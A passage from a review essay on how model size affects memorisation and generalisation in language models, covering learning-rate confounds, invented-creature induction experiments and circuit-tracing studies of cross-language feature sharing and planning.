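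These losses shrank as the models grew. On average, weight decay even slightly helped the largest models preserve the memorised passages. This pattern resembles the interference that Huang and colleagues found in small models learning rare tasks.

Eichin and colleagues say that their results contradict Tirumala and colleagues' finding that larger models memorise faster, but the two studies used different measures. Tirumala and colleagues counted correct tokens across the whole training text, while Eichin and colleagues followed a small sample of the passages that each model could recite by the end of training. A larger model can recite more passages, so its sample may include harder ones that take longer to learn. Exact recitation is also a fragile measure. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce it for 10% to 20% of the passages that earlier work had listed as memorised, probably because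 of small numerical differences between computers.

### The effect of the learning rate

Developers usually train larger models with lower learning rates, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia models on student essays that contained names, email addresses and phone numbers, and measured how well their probabilities distinguished these details from similar ones in essays the models had not seen. The largest model memorised the most when every model had the same learning rate, but the least when the researchers lowered its rate.

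A higher learning rate increased memorisation even between models at the same training loss, so further progress through the training data does not fully explain the effect. Larger models memorised more when training continued after held-out loss had reached its minimum. When training stopped at that minimum, size had no consistent effect across tasks, although larger models still memorised more on medical cases, where a model had to recall a diagnosis from an invented patient number.

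Tirumala and colleagues had checked for this problem in 2022 by repeating some runs at a range of learning rates. At any given rate, the larger models still memorised faster. But using the same rate for all models does not make the comparison neutral, because the largest model also memorised most of the essays under that condition. Their finding has stronger support from the fact that memorisation speed changed little among rates close to each model's best one. The essay result does not overturn the finding about speed either, because it concerns how much a model had memorised when it stopped, rather than how many passes it needed.

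Nguyen and colleagues used one learning rate for all their models, and it was too high for the largest 12-layer ones, which failed to converge. Some of the speed they attribute to size could therefore come from the learning rate. The learning rate can't explain why the same model learned the second set of random sequences faster than the first, because it didn't change between them.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tested whether models memorise less when they can find a rule. They invented job applicants, each with a portal number that followed from details in the application, and varied how hard the rule was to work out. When the rule was easy, the models learned to calculate the numbers and had memorised almost none of them when held-out loss was lowest. When the models could not learn the rule, they linked each number to the applicant's name. A larger model that can learn harder rules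 might therefore memorise less in some tasks, though results were similar across the sizes tested, which went up to 1 billion parameters.

### Storage without dependence

Llama 3.1's ability to recite a novel doesn't show that it relies on the novel when it explains a joke or solves an equation. Finding that a model stores more information doesn't show such reliance either, because capacity measurements cover only how much information a model holds, not what it uses that information for.

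Eichin and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can lose the ability to recite passages and still predict other text. They set to zero a tiny fraction of a 1-billion-parameter model's parameters, choosing those that had contributed most to memorising a sample of passages. The model stopped reciting the passages, and its loss on passages it had not memorised rose by less than 0.1. They got similar results with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The change may have blocked access to the memories without erasing them, and they did not test whether the models could still answer questions. A rise close to 0.1 would also matter, since Kim and colleagues reduced loss by less than that when they made a model almost ten times as large with ordinary settings.

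## An experiment in which larger models generalised less

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) taught models of different sizes the same invented facts. Surprisingly, the larger models generalised less from them. The researchers suggest this may be because a model that can quickly memorise each fact separately is under less pressure during training to learn what the facts have in common.

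They studied a type of generalisation called property induction, which means extending a property from one thing to similar things. People who hear that robins have sesamoid bones expect sparrows to have them too, but are much less sure about whales. They can infer this without knowing anything about sesamoid bones, because robins and sparrows have so much else in common. With real animals, it is hard to tell whether a language model has made this inference or whether its training data included the bones of sparrows, so the researchers invented their own animals.

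### Eight invented creatures

The researchers placed eight creatures in a tree with three levels. The whole set splits into two groups of four, and each group splits into two pairs. All eight creatures share two properties, the members of each group share two more, and the members of each pair share another two. The two members of a pair therefore have six properties in common, creatures from different pairs in the same group have four, and creatures from different groups have two.

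All the names and properties are made-up words. The text states only individual facts, such as "bisder gruffles deakly", and never mentions the groups or pairs. A model can therefore learn the tree only from which creatures share properties.

One creature, say bisder, also has an extra property, "chubbles bragely". The text never gives this property to ruper, the other creature in the pair. Each of the six remaining creatures has an extra property of its own, such as "chubbles rourly". A model that has learned the tree should assign a higher probability to "ruper chubbles bragely" than to "ruper chubbles rourly", although neither sentence appears in the text.

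The researchers added these facts to the training text of partly trained models. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion. For 5,000 steps, each batch contained 28 sequences of ordinary text and four of invented facts, phrased in 30 different ways. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds, each with new words in new places on the tree.

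### The induction advantage

The researchers measured generalisation with a score called the induction advantage. They gave the model the start of a sentence, including the verb, and compared the probabilities of the possible last words. Suppose the sentence starts "It is known that ruper chubbles", and a model gives these probabilities, which are invented for this example:

| Last word | Probability | Natural logarithm |
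|---|---|---|
| "bragely", from the other member of the pair | 0.12 | −2.12 |
| Extra property of one distant creature | 0.06 | −2.81 |
| Extra properties of four distant creatures | 0.03 each | −3.51 each |
| Extra property of the last distant creature | 0.015 | −4.20 |

The average logarithm for the six distant creatures is −3.51. The induction advantage is −2.12 − (−3.51) = 1.39, so the model gives "bragely" about four times the probability of a typical alternative. An advantage of zero would mean no preference for the closest relative's property. The researchers averaged this score over 12 sentence templates, ten of which were not in the training text.

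### Results

The models did generalise along the tree. Pythia (160 million parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 billion) both assigned the highest probability to the facts in the training text, followed by the property of the other member of the pair, and then the properties of distant creatures. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, the preference for the close relative's property disappeared. They also grouped the creatures by how similar the models' internal activity was for each name. This recovered the whole tree for OLMo 2 and nearly all of it for Pythia.

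Models trained on more ordinary text before the experiment generalised more strongly, but models with more parameters generalised less. The smallest model in each family had the largest induction advantage, and the advantage fell most clearly between the smallest and largest models. The larger Pythia models also memorised the facts faster, and their induction advantage was already lower over the first 1,000 steps.

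Sobotka and colleagues hypothesise that a large model memorises each fact before it has much to gain from learning the groups. A small model can't store the separate facts fast enough, so it lowers its loss sooner by learning which creatures belong together. The difference must be in speed, because every model had ample room for all 55 facts. Storing them would take at most a few thousand bits, even counting the spelling of the new words, and the smallest model could hold about 250 million bits at 3.6 bits per parameter.

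The hypothesis predicts that larger models memorise faster and generalise more slowly, and they did. But anything else that changes with model size could produce the same two trends. A more direct test would compare models of different sizes once they had memorised the facts equally well.

### Learning rates and starting points

The models differed in learning rate as well as size. According to the paper's appendix, each model in the size comparison kept the learning rate of its original training run. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) gives a peak rate of 0.001 for the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, and 0.00016 for the largest, with 2.8 billion, so the smallest model's learning rate was about six times the largest's.

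It is unclear how much of the result this explains, because the researchers did not test how the learning rate affects induction. They did recognise the problem elsewhere, since they used a single rate when they compared models with different amounts of earlier training. The finding about memorisation is more reliable, because the larger models memorised faster even though their learning rates were lower.

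The Pythia models were also well matched in that they had all been trained on the same text in the same order, and the standard starting point was step 50,000 of 143,000. The starting point is less clear for OLMo 2. Sobotka and colleagues give it as step 800,000 of 1.9 million, which fits the smaller model. But *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) gives training details that imply the 7-billion-parameter model trained for only about 930,000 steps, with more text in each.

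If the larger model also started from step 800,000, it had been trained on about 3.4 trillion tokens, twice as many as the smaller one. Sobotka and colleagues' finding implies that this extra training should have made it generalise better, so it can't explain why the larger model did worse. But the larger model's learning rate would have fallen to about a third of its peak by then, which might explain the worse result.

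Each fact also appeared in every batch, so a model was trained on it at least 5,000 times. The researchers chose this frequency because models failed to memorise the facts at all when they appeared less often. They later repeated the experiment at the original batch size, with 32 times as many sequences per batch and the same number of invented facts. The model still preferred the close relative's property, but it learned the preference more slowly. They ran this check only on the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the effect of size would hold at that batch size.

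This frequency may help explain why the result differs from that of Huang and colleagues, who found that larger models did better on invented tasks mixed into ordinary text. The larger models did better there partly because they remembered rare examples until the next one appeared, but even a small model has little time to forget a fact that every batch repeats.

Each model's score also depends on only three creatures, because each of the three seeds had one creature with a withheld property.

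### Comparing scores between models

The induction advantage is a ratio of probabilities, so it does not show how likely a model is to make the inference. Consider two invented models:

| Model | Probability of the close relative's property | Typical probability of a distant creature's property | Induction advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 1.10 |
| B | 0.08% | 0.01% | 2.08 |

Model B has almost twice the induction advantage, but model A is hundreds of times more likely to generate the statement that ruper chubbles bragely. A lower score in a larger model could therefore mean either that the model generalises less or that it gives more probability to all the invented properties. Sobotka and colleagues describe the absolute values of the score as fragile and compare them only between runs with the same batch size, which does not remove differences between models of different sizes.

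Supplying the verb also makes the test close to a multiple-choice question. The researchers supplied it because some of the invented names resembled real words and made the results unstable. With the verb supplied, the score measures which ending a model prefers after "ruper chubbles", not whether it would have produced the verb by itself.

### Whether the larger models made a mistake

It is unclear whether the models should infer that ruper chubbles bragely, because the training text never says so. They were trained on 5,000 batches that described ruper's other properties, and every batch also said that bisder chubbles bragely. If ruper did too, that fact would probably have appeared at some point. By contrast, a person who hears once that robins have sesamoid bones learns nothing from the fact that nobody mentioned sparrows. A model that predicted its training text perfectly would give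 "ruper chubbles bragely" a probability of zero.

The other creatures are further evidence against the inference. The six with extra properties form three pairs, and the two members of each pair have different extra properties. So the text contains a second pattern, that extra properties belong to individuals and not to pairs. A model that learned both the tree and this pattern would have generalised better than one that learned only the tree, but its induction advantage would be lower. The experiment can't distinguish such a model from one that has only memorised the facts.

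The test would have a clearer right answer if the text withheld a shared property. For example, the text could state that three of the four creatures in a group have a property, and the researchers could then ask whether the fourth has it too.

Language models are also known to extend facts too readily. Huang, Zhu and Guo (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found in five models that a single mechanism produces both correct and false inferences from new facts. When a model learns that two things go together, it extends the link to new cases, whether or not one causes the other. A model more prone to this would make more correct inferences and more false ones.

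Sobotka and colleagues also tested induction from facts in the prompt, but there the smaller model failed. The Pythia model with 160 million parameters could not even copy a property from the prompt when the same creature's name came up again, so they had to use the one with 1 billion.

### Larger models and overtraining

Training every model for the same number of steps can also put larger models at a disadvantage, because they learn faster and may start to overfit sooner. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Early in training, the larger models had lower perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on the worked solutions to held-out problems, but it then rose faster than in the smaller models.

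The larger models still generally had better test results, and accuracy stayed stable while perplexity rose. Ruan and colleagues' explanation is that a problem often has several valid solutions, and overtraining makes a model very confident in one of them. The model then gives a low probability to the solution in the test set, even if its own is also right. They call this over-memorisation.

The researchers tested a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters after three and ten epochs of training. Between the two, its score on problems similar to the training set rose slightly, from 75.6% to 76.4%, but its average on six less similar tests fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. Averaging the model's parameters from the two points in training raised its score on the less similar tests to 61.4%. The researchers did not report the comparison between three and ten epochs for the three Qwen2.5 models, so the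 results don't show that scores fall more in larger models.

Overtraining could explain part of Sobotka and colleagues' result. The larger models scored lower over the first 1,000 steps, which counts against this explanation, but by then the models had already read each fact at least 1,000 times.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, studied a similar kind of inference, but one with right answers. They trained models on about 310,000 facts about real people, places and things, then tested whether the models could work out missing facts, such as that A is C's grandfather if A is B's father and B is C's father. After long training, the largest models had a higher held-out loss than medium-sized ones. At each model's best point in training, however, the larger models could match the lowest loss, so size did harm here only when training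 went on too long.

### Memorising first and generalising later

Sobotka and colleagues' hypothesis assumes that a model that memorises quickly will then be under little pressure to generalise. Two studies from 2026 timed both processes, and each found that larger models memorised and generalised faster.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small models on half of a modular division table. To time memorisation separately, they trained the same models on equally large tables of random answers. The smaller models took longer to memorise than to learn division, and they answered the held-out questions correctly as soon as they could answer the training questions. Memorisation sped up more with size than learning division did, so the larger models memorised the table first and generalised later.

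This supports the idea of a race between the two processes, but the larger models did not stop at memorising. Doubling a model's size more than halves the epochs it needs to generalise, according to the researchers' fitted formula. Some small models generalised immediately even though they could have stored the whole training table, so the speed of memorisation also mattered more than capacity. With the three largest tables, no model size memorised first in all ten runs. If the same is true of invented creatures, a bigger tree might remove the larger models' disadvantage.

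In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained image generators on patterns of 36 black or white cells, divided into groups that each had to contain an even number of black cells. The models first learned to produce new patterns that obeyed this rule, and later began to reproduce training patterns. Larger models reached both points sooner, so the period between them did not necessarily get longer or shorter with size. The time before copying began grew almost in proportion to the amount of training data. Larger models could learn somewhat harder rules, but they also copied more by the end of training.

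Size stopped models from generalising at all in *Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025). Barron and White trained four models on sums and subtractions of one-digit numbers, leaving out every problem that combined 5 and 7. This ruled out the trick of reversing a sum from the training set. The results on the four missing problems, with ten attempts at each, were as follows:

| Parameters | Missing problems correct | Peak learning rate |
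|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 0.01 |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 0.01 |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 0.01 |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 0.00001 |

The three smallest models had the same learning rate, so the rate can't explain why only one of them succeeded. The largest model had a learning rate 1,000 times lower but still failed after 1.5 million steps. This result is the closest to Karpathy's view that a shortage of memory can help a model find patterns.

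But the test consists of only four problems, and the smallest model had not learned arithmetic in general. When the problems included numbers up to 19, it got none of the new sums right and fewer than 5% of the new subtractions. The researchers had also chosen its size by enlarging a tiny model until it was just big enough to learn the task. When they added 50 facts about capital cities to the training text, it could no longer do most of the arithmetic, and no model solved the missing problems.

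### Other tests of larger models

Larger models sometimes do worse on ordinary benchmarks too, but memorisation is not always the likely cause. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems on which models with up to 10 billion parameters averaged 66.1% and much larger ones averaged 41.5%. These problems made up 4% to 11% of each benchmark's questions. Since they are the ones on which small models did better, the averages don't show which models are better overall.

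*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports similar reversals in models that answer questions about images. When both models reasoned in writing before answering, most of the reversals on tests of knowledge disappeared. For example, only two of 17 remained on a test of science questions. But 17 of 35 remained on one test of visual perception. If memorising had made the larger models lose the ability to generalise, reasoning would probably not have helped so much.

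Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that larger models generalised better in a more realistic experiment, reported in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the same 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, then tested them on other subjects. The 14-billion-parameter model improved by 17.6 percentage points at programming and 19.2 at graduate-level science, while the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 1.9 and 8.8. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and seemed to imitate the length of the solutions more than the reasoning.

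As with over-memorisation, the result depended on when the models were tested, but here later tests showed better generalisation. Scores on other subjects often fell early in training before recovering and passing their starting level. If the researchers had tested only after one epoch, they would have concluded that even the 14-billion-parameter model generalised poorly, but it generalised well after eight.

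*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) separates the effect of size on familiar material from its effect on new material. The models learned to predict how people behave in psychology experiments. This table shows how much lower the loss was for a model ten times as large:

| Model family | Stage | Experiments of the kind used in fine-tuning | New experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
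| Qwen3 | Before fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 | After fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 | Before fine-tuning | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3 | After fine-tuning | 0.026 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the larger models' advantage on familiar experiments but little of it on new ones. If larger models had mainly memorised the training examples, their advantage should have lasted on the familiar experiments and shrunk on the new ones.

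## Concepts shared across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model

Most of the experiments so far measured generalisation by a model's output, but Douglas's claim that larger models share more across languages is about their internals. Sharing could make a model more sample-efficient. If one feature stands for smallness in every language, what a model learns about small things from English text may also help it in French. With a separate feature for each language, it would have to learn the same thing several times.

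The evidence closest to this claim comes from Anthropic, Douglas's company. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares how Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model use features across languages. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight commercial model.

### How circuit tracing works

A single unit of a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a replacement model whose parts are easier for people to interpret. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the original model's feed-forward layers, with a penalty for having many of its units, called features, active at once. The largest dictionary of features for Haiku had 30 million, with about 235 active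 per token. The researchers label a feature mainly by reading the texts on which it is most active.

The replacement model is an imperfect copy, so the researchers add terms that correct its errors on each prompt they study. They also reuse the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each position draws information from. With both, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

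A program then draws an attribution graph, with arrows from each feature to the features it influences. The strength of an arrow is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight connecting it to the second. For example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and is connected to a "Texas" feature by a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. If a "state" feature contributes another 1, the total is 3, and the "Texas" feature would become active if its threshold were below 3. Haiku's actual graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin, so a two-step inference and a direct association both contribute to the answer.

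A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. The program removes the features with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. The researchers then group related features by hand.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by strengthening or suppressing features in the original. When they replaced Haiku's "Texas" features with "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published circuits show only cases where the method worked.

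### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the start of a sentence, "The opposite of 'small' is", in English, French and Chinese. Haiku completed it with "large" in English and the word for "big" in the other two languages. The researchers divide the computation into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand (small) and a language.

Features on the word for "small" represent small size in all three languages. In the middle layers, features on the last token of the prompt represent the request for an opposite. Together these activate features for largeness, also shared by the three languages. Other features track the language of the prompt. Some, for instance, are active on an opening quotation mark in French text. These activate French output features, which express largeness as "grand".

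The graph does not explain an important step, which is how the opposite features lead to largeness. They seem to do this by changing which tokens the model attends to, but the method treats attention as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a concrete example of their method's weakness.

The researchers had put 27 features into the groups they labelled multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, because a feature can be active without influencing the answer enough to survive pruning. The researchers counted only features they had already judged to be multilingual, so 20 out of 27 is not an estimate of how much Haiku shares across languages in general.

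The interventions are stronger evidence. The researchers suppressed the features for one part of the computation and added others in their place. For the operation and the operand, they took the new features from an English prompt and used them in all three languages. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results, with strengths as multiples of normal activity:

| Change | Strength of the added features | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
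|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite to synonym | 6 times | "little" | "minuscule" | Chinese for "tiny" |
| Small to hot | 1.5 times | "cold" | "froid" | Chinese for "cold" |
| One language to another | 6 times | Chinese for "big" | "big" | "grand" |

Features from an English prompt produced sensible answers in French and Chinese. If Haiku had processed each language separately, the English features for "synonym" should have had little effect on its answer to a Chinese prompt.

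The researchers call the strength used in the synonym experiment unnatural. They had to raise the new features to six times their activity in an ordinary request for a synonym, and the answer started to change only at about four times. Haiku never reaches these levels when it reads ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show how much these features normally affect the answer. But the answer changed at roughly the same strength in all three languages. If the English features had suited English prompts better, they should have worked at a lower strength there. The operand experiment is better evidence that the languages share a circuit, because it needed much less strength.

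### English as the default

In Haiku, the features for largeness that are shared across languages often promote the English words "large" and "big" more strongly than their translations. French and Chinese answers depend more on additional features that promote a particular word in a particular language. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual and that English is the default output.

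Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a similar default in three open models by a different method. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in the other. They copied the internal state of the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. In a 34-layer Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, copying the state from a run that translated into English began to switch the output to English at about layer 16. The switch worked equally well when the state came from a different sentence, so at that depth the state carried the choice of English but not yet the content.

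Content came one layer later, at layer 17. In a multiple-choice reading test, copying the state from a run that had answered the same question correctly in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying the state from a different question left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. The choice between other languages came at about layer 24.

They found that the push towards English behaved like a single direction in the model's activity, but no set of dictionary features reproduced its effect. A feature dictionary can therefore miss a signal that matters to the output, and any count of shared features will leave such signals out.

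### Measuring feature overlap

To find out how common sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues measured feature overlap, the number of features active on both texts in a pair divided by the number active on at least one. If two texts each activate 100 features and have 50 in common, their overlap is 50/150, or a third.

The researchers used paragraphs on a wide range of topics, which Claude had translated into French and Chinese. They counted a feature as active if it was active anywhere in the paragraph, and calculated the overlap separately for each layer and pair of languages. As a baseline, they measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, because some features respond to things like punctuation or token position and will overlap whatever the paragraphs are about.

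An example with invented counts shows why the baseline matters:

| Model and texts | Active on the English text | Active on the French text | Active on both | Active on either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, translation | 400 | 350 | 150 | 600 | 0.25 |
| Larger, unrelated | 400 | 350 | 50 | 700 | 0.07 |
| Smaller, translation | 300 | 300 | 100 | 500 | 0.20 |
| Smaller, unrelated | 300 | 300 | 60 | 540 | 0.11 |

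The larger model's overlap for translations is a quarter higher than the smaller model's, but twice as high after subtracting the overlap for unrelated texts (0.18 against 0.09).

In the real measurements, overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. This fits the antonym circuit, in which the model first converts the words of one language into a concept and later converts a concept back into words. Haiku's overlap was higher than the smaller model's. The gap was largest for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, pairs that don't share a writing system. It was smaller for English with French, where both models had more overlap.

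Many English and French words look alike, so a model can share some features between those languages just by recognising similar spellings. It can't do that with Chinese, so the larger gap for Chinese suggests that Haiku's advantage is in features for meaning rather than spelling, as Douglas's claim requires.

A companion post, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does. The post does not specify the languages or layers, or whether the figure is adjusted for features that unrelated texts share. As the invented example shows, that adjustment alone can turn a difference of a quarter into a factor of two.

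### Why overlap rises with the length of the text

Six months later, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), members of the same team, noticed that the overlap between translations grew with the length of the text. In *Circuits Updates*, they considered two explanations. One was that accidental activity, or activity unrelated to meaning, dominated the measure. The other was that the model builds a fuller representation of a text as it reads, and that both languages share this representation.

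Accidental activations could easily have this effect, because a feature counts if it is active anywhere in the text. Suppose every feature is active by accident on 1% of tokens. In a text of 10 tokens, each feature has about a 10% chance of being active at least once, and the expected overlap between two unrelated texts is about 5%. In a text of 100 tokens, the chance is 63% and the expected overlap is 46%, even though the texts are still unrelated.

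To distinguish the explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared single sentences within paired English and French paragraphs. In most paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped more than the first. This is expected if the model builds up a fuller representation, because by the last sentence it has read the rest of the paragraph. Accidental activity should give first and last sentences the same overlap, since they are about equally long on average.

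Unrelated paragraphs showed the reverse, with first sentences overlapping more than last ones, as one would expect if the model's activity becomes more specific to a paragraph's subject as it processes more of the text. Accidental activity would not have produced this difference either.

Both tests therefore support the view that overlap reflects meaning, although some of it may still be accidental in long texts. The team asks readers to treat results in these updates as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The tests covered only English and French, where Haiku's advantage was smallest, and did not compare models of different sizes.

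### Two models that differ in more than size

Size is only one possible cause of the difference between Haiku and the smaller model. Anthropic's papers report that the smaller model has 18 layers, but not how many parameters it has or how its training differed from Haiku's. If Haiku trained on more text, or on more Chinese, that might be why it shares more across languages. More training made Sobotka and colleagues' models generalise better. Lindsey and colleagues describe the other model as both smaller and less capable, and they link sharing to capability.

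The two feature dictionaries also differed. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for the largest one they trained for each model:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Error in reproducing the model's activity | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |

It is hard to tell which model this favours. Larger dictionaries tend to split a general feature into several specific ones. No single feature was active on all twelve prompts the team collected that Haiku completes with the word "during", and features became less general as the dictionary grew. Splitting lowers the measured overlap, because the English and French versions of a text may activate different features for the same concept, so Lindsey and colleagues regard the generalisation they measure as a lower bound. By this argument, Haiku's larger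 dictionary would make its measured sharing too low.

But Haiku probably also represents more concepts than the smaller model, so even 30 million features may describe it more coarsely, and coarse features overlap more easily. The dictionary also misses about twice as much of Haiku's activity, and if the missing part is mostly specific to one language, the measured overlap is too high. Comparing with unrelated text corrects for features that are active on everything, but not for either of these problems.

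Models of similar size can also differ widely in how many features they share across languages. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this in several open models working on the same problem in different languages. Gemma shared 87–96% of features and Llama only 4–6%, while Qwen went from 11–15% in early layers to 50–62% in later ones. The paper suggests that architecture matters more than scale. A comparison of just two models is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size.

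Lindsey and colleagues also attribute the sharing of arithmetic features across contexts to scale. Haiku has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, like an entry in a memorised addition table. The same feature is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where the year of publication follows from a journal's founding date and volume number, so stored sums support generalisation in this case. But Ameisen and colleagues found addition features with the same structure, though less clear, in the 18-layer model. The smaller model added much better when the prompt began with "calc:", while Haiku did not need this cue. This suggests that the models differ more in how readily they use the circuit than in whether they have one.

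Finally, overlap in features does not show that a model can use in one language what it has learned in another. Anthropic's post says the results suggest it can, but a feature can be active in both languages without making a fact newly learned in one available in the other. The antonym interventions show that shared features control answers in several languages, but Anthropic reports them only for Haiku, so they can't show whether the smaller model shares less of its circuits. A direct test would teach models of several sizes a fact in one language, then ask about it in another.

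### Five sizes of one model family

Comparing models from one family is a fairer test of size. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so a sentence can change script without changing meaning. The models split the two versions into entirely different tokens. Karne used 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and gave every model a dictionary with the same number of features.

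The overlap between the two versions of the same sentence rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. For unrelated sentences in the two scripts, it fell from about 0.42 to about 0.21. The gap grew from 0.08 to 0.44, which supports Douglas's claim more clearly than the comparison with Haiku does. More than half of this increase came from the fall for unrelated sentences, so although the larger models shared more between scripts, they improved even more at distinguishing sentences with different meanings.

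The overlap for unrelated sentences fell in the larger model, which also eases the worry about coarse dictionaries. The same number of features probably describes a larger model more coarsely, but that should raise the overlap for unrelated sentences as well as for matching ones.

The overlap between a sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other was about 0.47 to 0.49 at every model size. Karne's tentative explanation is that larger models get better at recognising the same content across scripts but also become more sensitive to word choice. Part of the change with size may therefore be that models represent the exact sentence in finer detail.

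The study covers only one language and measures only the last token of each sentence. Karne did not change any features to see whether the shared ones affect the output. Models in one family can also differ in how much text they trained on.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) found that features are shared across languages less consistently than their labels suggest. Texts with the same content in different languages, scripts and wordings had an average overlap of 0.39, against 0.13 for a random baseline. But features whose labels described a meaning failed to respond to that meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in English, and more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script. A feature that looks like a universal concept in English may cover only the languages and scripts most common in the model's training data.

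### Planning circuits by model size

Researchers have also compared the circuits that models of different sizes use for planning, another ability that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku. When Haiku wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the whole ending, from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". The team found such planning features in about half of the poems it examined.

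Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They distinguish forward planning, in which the model represents a later word and that representation causes it to produce the word, from backward planning. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words leading up to the planned word.

The simplest task requires planning only one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model must choose "an" because "accountant" will follow. All the models usually chose "a", the more common article, when it was correct. The two smallest never chose "an", the middle two chose it more often as size increased, and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

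A smaller model may choose the wrong next word even when it can work out the information it needs. Hanna and Ameisen tested models on sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left, but they didn't use this in time and still wrote "are".

The researchers then traced the circuits and found that in the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and promoted "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an". When a model had chosen the wrong article, raising the features to five times their normal activity improved its choices considerably, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The middle-sized models therefore had part of the mechanism but did not activate it reliably. Far fewer of their planning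 features were active when they failed than when they succeeded.

In a Spanish version of the planning task, the models activated features for the English version of the coming noun before choosing between "el" and "la". English nouns have no grammatical gender, so the shared concept lacked the information the task required. The experiments on this version were less successful.

Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, models with at least 8 billion parameters often switched to the new rhyme, which is forward planning. But the words before the rhyme fit the new ending no better than the original words did, so there was little sign of backward planning in models of any size.

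In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models from four families and reached a different conclusion. To change a planned rhyme without using feature dictionaries, they calculated the average difference in a model's activity between lines with two different rhymes, then added that difference to the model's activity at the end of the first line. They report planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, although larger models rhymed more consistently.

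To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model supply that word again. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have made that rhyme more likely. This test is easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's, which required the new words to suit a new rhyme better than the old words did. Hanna and Ameisen's search also missed many rhyme features, so their intervention may have left part of the original plan in place. Whether planning appears only in larger models therefore depends partly on the method, and a feature-based search that finds no planning in a small model is weak evidence that the model doesn't plan.

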